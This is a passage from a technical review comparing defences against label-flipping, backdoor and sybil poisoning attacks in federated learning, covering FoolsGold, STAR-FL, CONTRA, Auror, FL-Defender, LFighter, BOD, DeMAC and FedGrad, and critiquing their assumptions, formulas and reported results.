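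Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum to FoolsGold and setting it to expect one attacker. They tested the combination against five sybils and a separate attacker who sent an update aimed straight at the poisoned model. FoolsGold removed the sybils and Multi-Krum removed the other attacker. Neither method could handle both attacks alone. However, the combination relies partly on an assumption about the number of attackers, which FoolsGold alone does not need, and Multi-Krum tends to remove honest clients whose data are unusual.

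Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, reproduced FoolsGold's advantage over plain averaging on CIFAR-10. They also point out that the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Fifty clients need 1,225 comparisons, which took Fung and colleagues less than 1.5 seconds, but 1,000 clients need 499,500.

Their own method, SybilWall, uses the same idea in a network without a central server, where each participant receives models only from its neighbours. A participant with just one sybil next to it would have no other sybil to compare it with, so participants also pass on signed records of other participants' models. In tests of SybilWall, attackers with fewer sybils succeeded more often. This is expected if similarity reveals attackers, and it removes much of the incentive to create sybils.

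### STAR-FL: judging groups instead of individuals

In *STAR-FL*, Tabassum and Wu (2026) look for a suspicious group of clients and then compare each client with its own past behavior. They designed the method to detect backdoors, reasoning that attackers mainly change the last layer to connect the trigger with the target label.

The server first applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the last-layer updates to find the directions in which they vary most. It keeps two of these directions, so each update becomes a point on a plane. It then divides the points into two groups using k-means, a standard clustering method. The server computes the average cosine similarity within each group and flags the group with the higher average, even if it is the larger one. It also removes points that lie too far from the centre of their group.

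This check makes the server flag someone even in a round without an attack, because k-means always produces two groups, and the updates in one are nearly always more similar to each other than those in the other. Such rounds were common in the main tests because the attackers poisoned their data only every third round to avoid notice.

The check against the past works in the opposite way and looks for clients who have changed. For each client, the server keeps a running average of its updates:

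$$R_i^t = \beta R_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta W_i^t$$

The server then computes the cosine similarity between $R_i^t$ and the latest update. A client that poisons only some rounds should score low when it switches. The server looks for two clusters in all the clients' scores and flags the smaller one, so this check relies on an honest majority, unlike the first.

The paper is inconsistent about how the server combines the two checks. In the text, the server removes an update only if both checks flag it, but in the pseudocode a single flag is enough. The pseudocode's rule would discard many more honest updates, since the similarity check flags a group in every round.

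The last step, robust aggregation, deals with poisoned updates that get through. For each parameter, the server counts how many of the remaining clients want to raise it and how many want to lower it. If the two counts differ by no more than a threshold of 3 or 4, the server moves the parameter in the reverse direction. An older defence called RLR (Robust Learning Rate) uses the same kind of rule on its own.

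Tabassum and Wu compared STAR-FL with other defences when 30% of 20 clients were malicious and half of the clients took part in each round. The attackers added a small plus sign to pictures from one class and relabelled them, for example from dog to horse. One of the two datasets in this table, Fashion-MNIST, contains small pictures of clothes. Both datasets were IID.

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST: main accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: attack success | CIFAR-10: main accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success |
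|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 92.3% | 100.0% | 78.1% | 77.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.3% | 77.4% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| RLR | 91.0% | 48.6% | 74.7% | 43.6% |
| FoolsGold | 91.9% | 39.5% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| STAR-FL | 90.0% | 3.6% | 72.6% | 4.1% |

STAR-FL was by far the best at stopping the attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 5.5 percentage points lower than with plain averaging, and the final model recognised only 52.6% of clean images of dogs, the class under attack. On CIFAR-100, the clients' data differed, and the attackers poisoned every round and scaled up their updates. STAR-FL reduced attack success to 7%, compared with 43% for FoolsGold.

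STAR-FL also uses the idea that attackers resemble one another, so FoolsGold's poor result on CIFAR-10 doesn't refute it. FoolsGold has trouble with IID data because the honest clients also share a goal. Tabassum and Wu still found that the malicious updates were more uniform than the honest ones, and comparing whole groups can use that difference even when many honest clients closely match another client.

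How much did the similarity check contribute? The authors tested the parts of STAR-FL separately, but only with 10% of the clients malicious. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Parts in use | Main accuracy | Accuracy on clean dogs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity check | 78.2% | 69.2% | 4.6% |
| Check against the past | 78.3% | 67.7% | 6.5% |
| Both checks | 78.0% | 63.8% | 4.2% |
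| Robust aggregation | 75.3% | 57.4% | 4.7% |
| All three | 74.6% | 57.7% | 3.2% |

Robust aggregation alone did about as well as the full method. The difference between 4.7% and 3.2% on CIFAR-10 is only about 15 pictures, because the test set has 1,000 images of dogs. On Fashion-MNIST, robust aggregation alone did slightly better, with an attack success rate of 1.3% against 2.3%. But the similarity check alone was just as good at stopping the attack on CIFAR-10, and it preserved much more accuracy. The paper gives no result for plain averaging with 10% malicious clients, so it's hard to tell how strong the attack was to begin with.

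The results at 30% are better evidence for the two checks. RLR, which is essentially the robust aggregation step without the two checks, let 43.6% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed, while STAR-FL let 4.1% succeed. The checks probably account for most of that difference, but finding out which one mattered more would require separate tests at 30%.

### Honest clients with similar data

The main objection to all these methods is that they also reduce the weight of honest clients with similar data. Suppose two hospitals treat the same kinds of patients and their updates have a similarity of 0.95. By the calculation in the worked example above, both would get a weight of 0. Pardoning wouldn't help, because each hospital is the other's closest match and their highest similarities are equal. If no other client had data on a certain disease, the model would never learn to recognise it. Summing the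 updates over many rounds can make this worse, since it makes any shared goal easier to detect, including an honest one.

FoolsGold's rescaling step helps when all clients are equally similar. If each client's highest similarity to another is 0.8, every weight starts at 0.2 and ends at 1. But a single unusual client can undo this. Suppose a lone attacker joins, and its highest similarity to any other client is 0.3. Pardoning reduces that to about 0.11, so the attacker's initial weight is 0.89. The honest clients' weights of 0.2 become 0.23 after rescaling, and the logit step turns them into 0, so the attacker alone would control the model.

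Fung and colleagues reply that honest updates rarely become that similar in practice, because each client trains on small random batches. In their tests on digits and faces, attack success stayed below 1% even when every honest client had a uniform sample of all classes. This is good evidence that sybils can't hide among similar honest clients, but it doesn't show how much influence the honest clients lost.

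Awan, Luo and Li (2021), in *CONTRA*, measured that loss in a larger system. They used 100 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 50 for a set of loan records, with only a tenth of the clients taking part in each round. When 5% to 50% of the clients flipped labels, FoolsGold held attack success to an average of 3.2% across the three datasets, but the models' accuracy averaged 76.3%, about ten points lower than without any attack. Awan and colleagues attribute the loss to FoolsGold mistaking honest clients for attackers.

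CONTRA differs from FoolsGold in two main ways. It scores each client by the average of its $k$ highest similarities instead of the single highest. With $k = 10$, two honest clients with a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.1 to everyone else would each score only 0.185. CONTRA also keeps a reputation for each client, which falls when the client's score is above a set threshold and rises when it is below. Clients with a better reputation are more likely to take part in later rounds.

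In the same tests, CONTRA reduced attack success to 0.9% and raised accuracy to 80.8%, roughly halving the loss of accuracy. But because of the averaging, a pair of sybils would get the same harmless score of 0.185 as the honest pair. The server therefore has to choose $k$ from an estimate of the number of attackers, which FoolsGold was designed to avoid. An honest client with a bad reputation also gets fewer chances to contribute. The printed algorithm computes the weights from similarities measured before pardoning, so the pardoning step has no effect on the weights.

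Like FoolsGold, CONTRA works less well against a lone attacker. On MNIST, attack success rose from 1.9% with 20 malicious clients to 8.4% with one, and accuracy fell from 85.2% to 81.2%. Adding Multi-Krum reduced attack success to 2.7%.

Awan and colleagues also tested backdoors, with a third of the clients malicious and nearly IID data. FoolsGold held attack success on CIFAR-10 to 3.9%, whereas Tabassum and Wu reported 71.3%. One possible reason is that Tabassum and Wu's attackers behaved honestly in two rounds out of three, which would have made their histories resemble those of honest clients more closely. Whatever the reason, the results differ too much to judge FoolsGold by any single experiment.

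Another answer to the objection is to set an absolute limit on similarity. FoolsGold's rescaling makes each client's weight depend on how similar the others are, but *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) rejects a client only if its cosine similarity to another client exceeds a fixed tolerance for that round. The method targets colluding attackers who send almost identical updates, and the tolerance can be high enough to spare honest clients who are only moderately similar. It might still reject two hospitals with a similarity of 0.95.

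A gentler option is to merge similar updates instead of rejecting them. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) describes an earlier defence that groups highly similar updates, combines each group into one update and then extracts a plausible clean update from the results. If each group counts once, a thousand sybils have no more influence than one, and two hospitals with similar updates have them combined rather than rejected. The 2026 paper's own method takes the opposite approach to FoolsGold by changing the clients' training so that honest updates become more alike, which should make the malicious ones stand out.

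## Poisoned updates depart from an honest majority in the attacked classes

The opposite approach is to look for clients whose updates differ from the rest. Honest clients all train the model for the same task, so most of their updates should form one large group. An attacker who relabels dogs as cats has a different aim only for those two classes, so the attacker's update should differ from the group in the rows for dog and cat and stay close to it in the other rows.

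This approach handles two cases where FoolsGold does badly. It can catch a lone attacker because it doesn't need a second one for comparison, and it works better when honest clients have similar data because their updates form a tighter group. However, it depends on most clients being honest.

### How far an attacker stands out

With IID data, the signal can be very strong. Suppose 50 clients share CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images equally, so that each has 1,000. A client's bias gradient for class $k$, taken over all its images, is $\bar p_k - f_k$, the average predicted probability minus the share of images with that label. About a tenth of each honest client's images are dogs, and chance makes this share vary with a standard deviation of

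$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

An attacker who relabels all its dogs as cats raises the dog entry by about 0.1 and lowers the cat entry by the same amount. Each shift is more than ten standard deviations, and the other eight entries don't change. Real updates are noisier because clients take many steps and their models' predictions differ, but the attacker's update is far from the others to begin with.

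Like the change in the gradient, the damage is concentrated in the attacked classes. In six label-flipping attacks by Tolpegin and colleagues, the model's recall on the source class fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. The combined change for the eight classes not under attack never exceeded 0.34 points.

An honest majority among all clients is not always enough. Jebreel and colleagues, whose defence LFighter appears below, normally require that attackers make up no more than half of the clients who hold the source class, because only those clients have examples that contradict the false labels. In the earlier MNIST example, the two sybils outnumbered the one honest client with 1s, and that client would have looked unusual too.

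### Auror and the source class's row

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016) introduced this approach in *AUROR*. In their tests, 30 users trained a classifier for handwritten digits (MNIST) or German traffic signs and sent the server gradients with random noise added for privacy. Each malicious user filled their dataset with copies of their images from one class, all labeled as another class. When 30% of users did this on MNIST, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on average.

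Auror doesn't assume in advance that the last layer matters. The server does the following:

1. For each parameter in the model, it uses k-means to split the users into two groups by their gradient values from the first ten iterations.
2. If the centres of the two groups are further apart than a threshold $\alpha$, it treats the parameter as a possible sign of an attack.
3. For each such parameter, it marks the smaller group as suspicious.
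4. It removes every user who was in the suspicious group for more than half of these parameters, then retrains the model without them.

All the parameters that passed the threshold were in the last layer, and there were 64 of them when the attackers relabelled 7s as 8s. Shen and colleagues plot one of these, the bias of the "8th node". This node belongs to one of the two attacked classes, digit 7 if the count starts at one or digit 8 if it starts at zero.

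Auror found every attacker when 10%, 20% or 30% of the users were malicious. Retraining brought attack success below 5% on both datasets and reduced accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. In the attack on 7s, two honest users fell into suspicious groups, but for only three of the 64 parameters.

These attackers were easy to find, however, because each held a single class while the honest users held a mix of classes. Early in training, an honest user who had only 8s would have looked much the same as an attacker who had only images falsely labeled as 8s. Auror's success therefore depends on honest users having similar data.

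The attackers became harder to detect when they mixed in correctly labelled images. Shen and colleagues had 20% of the users relabel some 5s as 3s. Auror detected all of these users when 18% of the attackers' data was poisoned and none when 14% was. The undetected attack succeeded 34% of the time. Shen and colleagues consider that too low for the attackers to achieve their goal, but a car that misread one stop sign in three would be dangerous. The threshold $\alpha$ also has to suit the dataset, and was 0.02 for the digits and 0.0045 for the traffic signs.

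Tolpegin and colleagues narrowed the search from every parameter to a single class row. They trained for 200 rounds with 50 clients and IID data, and the server picked five clients per round. For each update from round 10 onwards, the server took the row for the suspected source class, rescaled each entry to zero mean and unit variance, and used PCA to reduce the row to two dimensions. If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it can repeat the analysis for every class.

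The attackers' points formed a visibly separate cluster on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whether 2%, 4%, 10% or 20% of the clients were malicious. The method can therefore make even a lone attacker visible, since 2% of the 50 clients is one client. The server would have picked that client about 19 times, so it would account for about 19 of the roughly 950 points.

Pooling updates from many rounds keeps honest updates in the majority. When ten of the 50 clients are malicious, attackers make up at least three of the five chosen clients in about 5% of rounds, or roughly nine of the 190. A server that judged each round separately would mistake the attackers for the honest majority in those nine. The clusters stayed apart in the pooled data, though they might not have if honest updates had changed a lot as the model improved. Waiting to collect updates from many rounds also did little harm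 in these tests. When the attackers stopped after round 75, the final model recognised the source class about as well as if they had never taken part.

But Tolpegin and colleagues' method stops at plotting the clusters. They give no rule for separating them, report no true or false positive rate, and don't test on non-IID data. The plots are good evidence that the source row contains the signal, but they don't show how often a server could act on it correctly.

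### Why the rest of the model hides the attack

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer explain the pattern with the error term $p - y$. As the model improves, the errors for the untouched classes shrink, because attackers and honest clients want the same predictions there. The errors for the source and target classes stay large because, in each round, the attackers train the model to label some dogs as cats and honest clients then correct it.

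The untouched classes dilute this difference. Suppose two updates are identical except in the attacked rows, where they point in opposite directions. If the shared part is $a$ times as long as the attacked part, the cosine similarity between the whole updates is

$$\frac{a^2 - 1}{a^2 + 1}$$

This is 0 when the two parts have the same length, 0.8 when the shared part is three times as long, and 0.98 when it is ten times as long. In the last case, the two clients would look nearly identical to a server that compared their whole updates.

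The earlier layers make the dilution worse. Many classes share their features, and each neuron there receives an error signal that combines the errors of all the classes, so the attack's effect is mixed with theirs. Large networks also contain many redundant parameters. *Byzantine-robust* rules that measure whole updates, such as Krum, therefore have a harder task as models grow.

Jebreel and colleagues measured the effect by training one client twice from the same model, first on correct CIFAR-10 labels and then with its cats relabelled as dogs. The table compares the two updates.

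| Part of the update | Angle between the two | Length, correct labels | Length, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.41° | 351,123 | 351,107 |
| Last layer | 69° | 72.9 | 100.2 |
| Source and target rows | 115° | 23.4 | 64.4 |
| Other eight rows | 18° | 55.3 | 66.0 |

The whole-model figure probably exaggerates how well the attack hides. These lengths are changes in the model divided by the learning rate of 0.01, so 351,123 would mean that the network's 11 million parameters typically moved by about 1 in a single round. Weights in such a network normally move far less. The running statistics in its normalisation layers may account for most of the length, and false labels would hardly affect them. The comparison within the last layer avoids this problem and supports the argument well, since the attacked rows point in largely opposite directions while the others nearly agree.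 (The lengths of the two groups of rows are somewhat too small for the last layer's total, so the figures may be approximate.)

Backdoors leave a weaker signal in the gradient than label flips because the attacker's clean examples partly cancel the triggered ones (see the section on gradients). Early in training, though, the shared model usually predicts the correct class despite the trigger, so each triggered example still produces a large error against the attacker's label. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) also finds that backdoored gradients deviate from normal ones. It looks for outliers among fragments of the gradient, on the view that a single measure of the whole is too coarse.

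### FL-Defender: the angle from the centre

FL-Defender, the method that Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer built on this analysis, tries to remove the irrelevant information without knowing which classes are under attack. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every two clients' last-layer gradients. Each client now has a list of similarities, one for each client in the round.
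2. It uses PCA to reduce each list to a point on a plane.
3. It takes the median of each coordinate as the centre, then computes the cosine similarity $c_k$ between client $k$'s point and that centre.
4. It adds $c_k$ to the client's running total $H_k$.
5. It finds the first quartile $Q_1$, the value that a quarter of the totals fall below, and gives each client the weight

$$\gamma_k = \frac{\max(0,\; H_k - Q_1)}{\max_j (H_j - Q_1)}$$

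6. It averages the clients' models using these weights.

The first step turns a difference in a few rows into a difference in the whole list. Suppose eight honest clients have similarities of about 0.5 to each other and 0 to two attackers, who have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. An honest client's list has high values for the honest clients and low values for the attackers, and an attacker's list has the reverse. PCA normally subtracts the average list first, which puts the zero point between the two groups. The honest clients then lie in nearly the opposite direction from the attackers, so $c_k$ is close to 1 for honest clients and close to −1 for attackers. The attackers' similarity to each other helps to separate them, but the server uses the median to decide which group to trust.

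In a trial with 20 CIFAR-10 clients, four of them malicious, the raw last-layer gradients didn't clearly separate attackers from honest clients, even with IID data. The similarity lists clearly separated them on IID data for both label flips and backdoors. With non-IID data, the lists still separated label flippers, but backdoor attackers were hard to tell from honest clients.

The next table shows the full test of label flipping, in which four of the 20 clients relabelled dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, or positive film reviews as negative. The non-IID data came from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 1$. The last row gives the results of plain averaging without an attack.

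| Defence | IID: dogs recognised | IID: attack success | Non-IID: dogs recognised | Non-IID: attack success | Positive reviews recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44.0% | 33.6% | 44.2% | 29.6% | 46.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 54.2% | 25.3% | 48.8% | 32.3% | 56.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.9% | 37.7% | 21.5% | 51.5% | 30.4% |
| FoolsGold | 63.0% | 16.4% | 51.1% | 25.5% | 86.4% |
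| FL-Defender | 65.1% | 15.0% | 58.1% | 16.6% | 86.4% |
| No attackers | 63.6% | 15.6% | 66.7% | 14.9% | 85.9% |

With IID data, FL-Defender stopped the attack completely, since the model mistakes 15.6% of dogs for cats even without one. It beat FoolsGold by only 14 pictures out of 1,000. It beat FoolsGold by much more with non-IID data, but the model still recognised 8.6 percentage points fewer dogs than without an attack. Extra dogs mistaken for cats made up only 1.7 points of that loss, so the model must have confused the rest with other classes, perhaps because the attackers had held many of the training images of dogs.

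Two other results support the dilution argument. Multi-Krum, which compares whole updates, did worse than no defence, although four attackers is within its theoretical limit of eight. On the film reviews, where both classes are under attack and there are no unrelated rows to remove, FL-Defender and FoolsGold did equally well.

The backdoor attackers put a small white square on pictures of cars and labelled them as planes, or on pictures of 9s and labelled them as 0s. FL-Defender and FoolsGold both stopped the attack on non-IID MNIST. Only FL-Defender stopped it on IID CIFAR-10. No method did well on non-IID CIFAR-10, although FL-Defender reduced attack success the most.

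Even when all 20 clients are honest, the quartile rule gives the lowest five a weight of zero in every round. As the totals accumulate, these are likely to be the same clients each time. Without an attack, the rule changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points with IID data and 0.9 with non-IID data, but a client with rare data could lose its influence entirely. The running total also disadvantages clients that the server seldom picks, because they have fewer chances to add to it. This problem could not appear in the tests because all 20 clients took part in every round.

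Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer designed FL-Defender for at most 20% attackers. They argue that a higher share is unrealistic in a system like Gboard, where an attacker would have to compromise an enormous number of phones. That is reasonable for real devices, but not for sybils if accounts are cheap to open. Above 25% attackers, the quartile rule can no longer remove them all. The rest might still get small weights if all the attackers' totals were similarly low, but the paper doesn't test this.

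### LFighter: finding the attacked classes first

LFighter, by Jebreel and colleagues, tries to find the source and target classes directly. For IID or moderately non-IID data, the server measures the length of each class row in every client's last-layer gradient and adds up the lengths for each class across clients. It takes the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target, keeps only those two rows from each client, and uses k-means to split the clients into two clusters.

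It then has to decide which cluster is malicious. Choosing the smaller one would follow from an honest majority, but Jebreel and colleagues also found that attackers' gradients were more alike than honest ones. The server therefore combines size and density in one score. For a cluster $C$ among $m$ clients, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the gradients of clients $i$ and $j$, the score is

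$$s(C) = \frac{|C|}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \max_{j \in C} \theta_{ij}$$

The server discards the cluster with the lower score. Suppose 14 honest clients have an average largest angle of 80° and six attackers have one of 40°. The scores are $0.7 \times 80 = 56$ and $0.3 \times 40 = 12$, so the server removes the attackers. With ten honest clients and ten attackers, the scores are 40 and 20, and the server still removes the attackers.

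This lets LFighter handle up to 50% attackers, but at that point it relies entirely on the attackers' updates being more alike than the honest clients' updates, which is FoolsGold's assumption. The rule can also discard the wrong group when honest clients are the majority. If 12 honest clients had an average largest angle of 30° and eight attackers had one of 50°, their scores would be 18 and 20, so the server would discard the honest clients. An attacker could try to cause this by making its accounts' updates more varied.

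The tests used 100 clients for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10, with attackers making up between 0% and 50% of them. LFighter remained effective across this range. Nearly every attack succeeded against FoolsGold on IID MNIST, where honest clients were very similar. Jebreel and colleagues present most of these results as graphs, but they give exact figures for how much the source class's accuracy varied during training, measured as the standard deviation over the rounds divided by the mean. On non-IID CIFAR-10, this was 0.14 for plain averaging without an attack. With half the clients malicious, it was 0.17 for LFighter, 0.38 for plain averaging and 0.40 for FoolsGold.

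When each client holds only one class, attackers who relabel 7s as 1s look much like honest owners of 1s, so the server needs a different procedure. It sorts clients into many clusters, looks for two clusters with the same largest row, and removes the smaller. It also removes any client that doesn't fit into a cluster. In a test with 100 single-class clients, ten of whom held 1s, this procedure flagged no honest client. It works only if there are fewer attackers than honest owners of the target class.

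The server must also know which procedure to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that it inspect a plot of the gradients, ask clients which classes they hold, or infer the classes from the signs of the bias entries. A malicious client can lie about its classes, and the signs are not always reliable for a batch. Jebreel and colleagues test LFighter only on label flipping and leave backdoors for later work.

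### Reading only the biases

Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues (2025) use far less of the update in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*. Their method, Bias Outlier Detection (BOD), examines only the last layer's biases, which are ten of the more than 537,000 parameters in one of their networks.

For each client, the server computes the smallest and largest of the ten bias changes, their standard deviation and their skewness, which measures how lopsided they are. Poisoning should make the smallest change more negative and the largest more positive, because the attacker lowers the bias of the source class and raises that of the target. If an attacker adds a trigger to half of its dog images and relabels them as horses, it poisons 5% of its data, assuming the ten classes are equally common. The bias gradient's entries for dogs and horses then each shift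 by up to 0.05 in each step. For a client with 5,000 images, a shift of 0.05 is about 12 times the standard deviation that chance would produce in honest clients' label shares.

A client passes the check if its smallest change is above the 75th percentile of all clients' smallest changes, its largest change is below the median largest change, and either its standard deviation or its skewness is below the median. At most three of ten clients can pass the first condition, so with one attacker the server would discard at least six of the nine honest updates. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge losing some honest updates but don't report a false positive rate.

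They tested BOD alone and with RLR, the sign-voting rule from the previous section. One of ten clients was malicious, and the data were IID. Lockdown, another defence in the comparison, restricts each client to its own subset of the parameters and removes parameters that too few clients support.

| Defence | Attack success: CIFAR-10, small network | Attack success: CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | Attack success: Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy: CIFAR-10, small network | Accuracy: CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | Accuracy: Fashion-MNIST |
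|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91.0% | 43.2% | 100.0% | 79.5% | 85.1% | 93.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 99.8% | 47.7% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 76.1% | 93.3% |
| RLR | 3.6% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 54.1% | 57.5% | 92.5% |
| Lockdown | 69.5% | 6.3% | 69.0% | 53.7% | 85.1% | 89.9% |
| BOD | 8.3% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 73.7% | 77.9% | 92.2% |
| BOD with RLR | 7.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Ten numbers per client were enough to stop most of the attack. The price was 6 to 7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is what one would expect if the server throws away most honest updates. Lockdown was better on the larger network, where it lost no accuracy, but it failed on the smaller ones. (The paper is unclear about how much data the attacker poisoned. One passage says half of the source class, another half of all its data.)

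In a further test, four of 40 clients each used one part of the trigger. BOD reduced attack success from 66.0% to 4.5%, with 72.8% accuracy. Multi-Krum did about as well, with 4.9% attack success and a higher accuracy of 77.0%, though Wilkerson and colleagues count the result as a success for BOD.

The honest majority mattered more in a test on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, whose data naturally differ. When 10% of the clients were malicious, the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time against BOD. When 30% were malicious, it succeeded 98.7% of the time against BOD alone and 99.9% against RLR alone, but only 1.5% against the two together. Presumably BOD removed enough attackers for the honest clients to win RLR's vote.

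Wilkerson and colleagues also argue that reading fewer parameters reduces the risk to privacy. This is true for the inputs, which are hard to reconstruct from ten numbers, but less true for the labels, which can be inferred more directly from the bias entries than from any other part of the update.

### Reading only the length

GradScore is the length of the last-layer gradient. Yang, Gu and He, in *Towards defending adaptive backdoor attacks in Federated Learning*, use it in a defence called FLSec, which ranks clients by GradScore and discards those with the highest scores. They assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and usually treat the lower-scoring half as honest.

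For a single example, the length of the weight gradient is

$$\|p - y\| \cdot \|h\|$$

so it depends on how wrong the prediction is and how large the features are. Suppose a trained three-class model gives the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). If the label is class 1, the error has a length of about 0.024. If an attacker changes the label to class 2, the length is about 1.39, which is 57 times as large. An untrained model that gives each class a probability of $\tfrac13$ has an error of the same length whatever the label is. GradScore is therefore most useful once the model has nearly converged, and Yang and colleagues switch it on only then.

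In one test on MNIST, an attacker sent a single scaled update. Attack success was 99.8% without a defence and 0.4% with FLSec, while accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the model trained without an attack. On a set of loan records, attack success fell from 98.1% to zero. But almost any measure of length should catch a scaled update. (The paper gives the "pruning rate" for the MNIST test as 90%, which must be the share of clients that the server keeps, since one of ten was malicious.)

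The follow-up system, *DeMAC* (Yang, Gu and He), was tested under harder conditions. On non-IID CIFAR-10, three of the ten clients in each round attacked without scaling their updates. When the attack began at round 80, DeMAC suppressed it, while Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and another robust average all failed. However, DeMAC had an advantage because it assumes that the server knows how many attackers there are. It failed along with all the others on MNIST when four of the ten clients attacked from round 10, before the model was stable.

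DeMAC also turns on its defence automatically, once the shared model's accuracy on the server's validation set has changed by less than a threshold in every recent round. The choice of threshold can determine whether an attack succeeds. On strongly non-IID MNIST ($\alpha = 0.1$) with an attack at round 60, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with a threshold of 0.5 percentage points, because the defence hadn't yet started, and 1.3% of the time with a threshold of 0.6 percentage points.

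Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that scaling an update doesn't change its GradScore, but the proof uses the gradient that the client computed before scaling. If the server instead estimates the gradient from the update, the score scales by the same factor as the update. An attacker could therefore halve its score by halving its update, although this would also weaken the attack.

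## Combining both rules as training proceeds

Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced the by-class gradient sum in their backdoor defence FedGrad, argue that honest clients become more alike as training proceeds. In early rounds, honest updates scatter and the attackers' updates cluster, which suits FoolsGold because it works best when honest clients differ. Majority-based rules work best later, once the honest clients' models have converged into a tight group. FedGrad therefore starts with one filter, adds a second after a set number of rounds, and uses a trust score to keep clients that the filters flag only occasionally.

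A comparison of ten clients, three of them malicious, supports the first half of this claim. The attackers' by-class sums were very similar to each other, while the honest clients' sums varied widely. Nguyen and colleagues don't show how these similarities change from round to round, so the second half is supported mostly by argument, though it is consistent with the results for DeMAC, whose majority-based rule failed against an attack that began before the model was stable.

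However, models can converge without their updates becoming more similar in direction. Correctly labelled examples produce smaller gradients as the model improves, so every honest model ends its round close to the shared model. Suppose two honest updates are perpendicular and have length 1. If both shrink to a tenth of that length, the distance between them falls from 1.41 to 0.14, but their cosine similarity is still 0. FedGrad's second filter groups clients by cosine similarity and then uses distance to decide which group is honest, so only the distance step clearly benefits from convergence.

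### The soft filter

The first filter, which FedGrad calls the soft filter, runs in every round and uses only the last layer's weights:

1. The server averages the clients' last-layer weights $W_i$ into $W_*$ and their last-layer weight gradients into $\nabla_*$. Clients with more data count for more.
2. It gives each client a score:

$$cs_i = \frac{(W_i - W_*)\cdot\nabla_*}{\|W_i - W_*\|\,\|\nabla_*\|}$$

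3. It rescales the scores so that the lowest in the round is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. It averages each client's score with those from the earlier rounds in which the client took part.
5. It flags every client whose average is above $\min(0.5, \text{median})$, where the median is taken over the clients in the round.

The score is a cosine, so it does not depend on how far a client is from the average. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless justify it by distance, arguing that similar attackers pull the average towards themselves, so poisoned models should lie closer to it than honest ones. Suppose the average update is one unit to the right. Clients that move 0.9 and 1.1 units to the right are equally close to the average, but the first scores +1 and the second −1. A client that moves five units to the left also scores +1, although it is six units from the average.

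The sign is a bigger problem. In an example with seven honest clients and three attackers, the honest updates are all perpendicular to each other, and the attackers send identical updates perpendicular to all the honest ones. Every update has length 1 and every client has the same amount of data. As expected from the argument, the attackers are closer to the average, at a distance of 0.75 compared with 0.98 for the honest clients. But the honest clients score 0.15 and the attackers −0.47. After rescaling, these scores become 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.5, and the filter flags all seven honest clients and no attackers. With the opposite sign, it would flag only the three attackers.

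In FedGrad's own tests, the soft filter caught 95% of attackers. This may be because the software uses the opposite sign from the published formula. Or perhaps the attackers in those tests moved less in the average direction than the honest clients did, so the filter caught them for departing from the majority rather than for resembling each other.

The threshold causes false positives whichever sign is used. About half of any set of scores lies above the median, and the limit of 0.5 can only lower the threshold, so that more clients are flagged. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the server picked ten clients per round and a quarter of all clients were malicious, so a round had 2.5 attackers on average. Even if the filter caught all of them, it would also flag at least 2.5 of the 7.5 honest clients, or a third. In a round without attackers, it would flag at least five of the ten clients.

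### The hard filter

The second filter, the hard filter, describes each client by how its per-class gradient sums compare with everyone else's. For each pair of clients, the server computes one cosine similarity from the weight sums and another from the bias entries. With ten clients, each gets a list of 20 numbers. The server then splits the clients into two groups with k-means. FL-Defender uses similar lists but builds them from the full last-layer gradients.

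To decide which group is honest, the server uses a version of Krum to find the client whose model lies closest to its neighbours. It assumes that this client is honest and flags every client in the other group. With ten clients and an estimate of two attackers, the server compares each client with its six nearest neighbours. If there were three attackers, each would have only two fellow attackers, so at least four of its neighbours would be honest clients, whose models should be further away.

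This step brings back some of Krum's weaknesses. It needs an estimate of the number of attackers, and it compares whole models, where irrelevant parameters can hide an attack. In FedGrad's comparison, Krum began to fail around round 640 against attackers who kept their models close to the shared one. Nguyen and colleagues explain that Krum misses such models when training converges, which is when the hard filter is supposed to be most useful. A wrong choice also does more harm here, because the server would then accept the attackers' group and flag the honest one.

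The server averages each pair's similarities over all the rounds in which both clients took part. This history can't have contributed much, because the same two clients are rarely selected together. The CIFAR-10 tests followed a standard setup with 200 clients. If the server picks ten of them at random each round, a given pair is selected together about 2.3 times in 1,000 rounds. In the usual setup for the handwriting dataset EMNIST, the server picks 30 of 3,383 clients, and a given pair is selected together about once in 13,000 rounds.

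Nguyen and colleagues suggest filling the gaps by inferring a pair's similarity from other clients. They calculate that 100 clients would need only about 25 rounds if a fifth of them took part each time. But cosine similarities constrain each other only loosely. If A has a similarity of 0.5 with both B and C, the similarity between B and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1.

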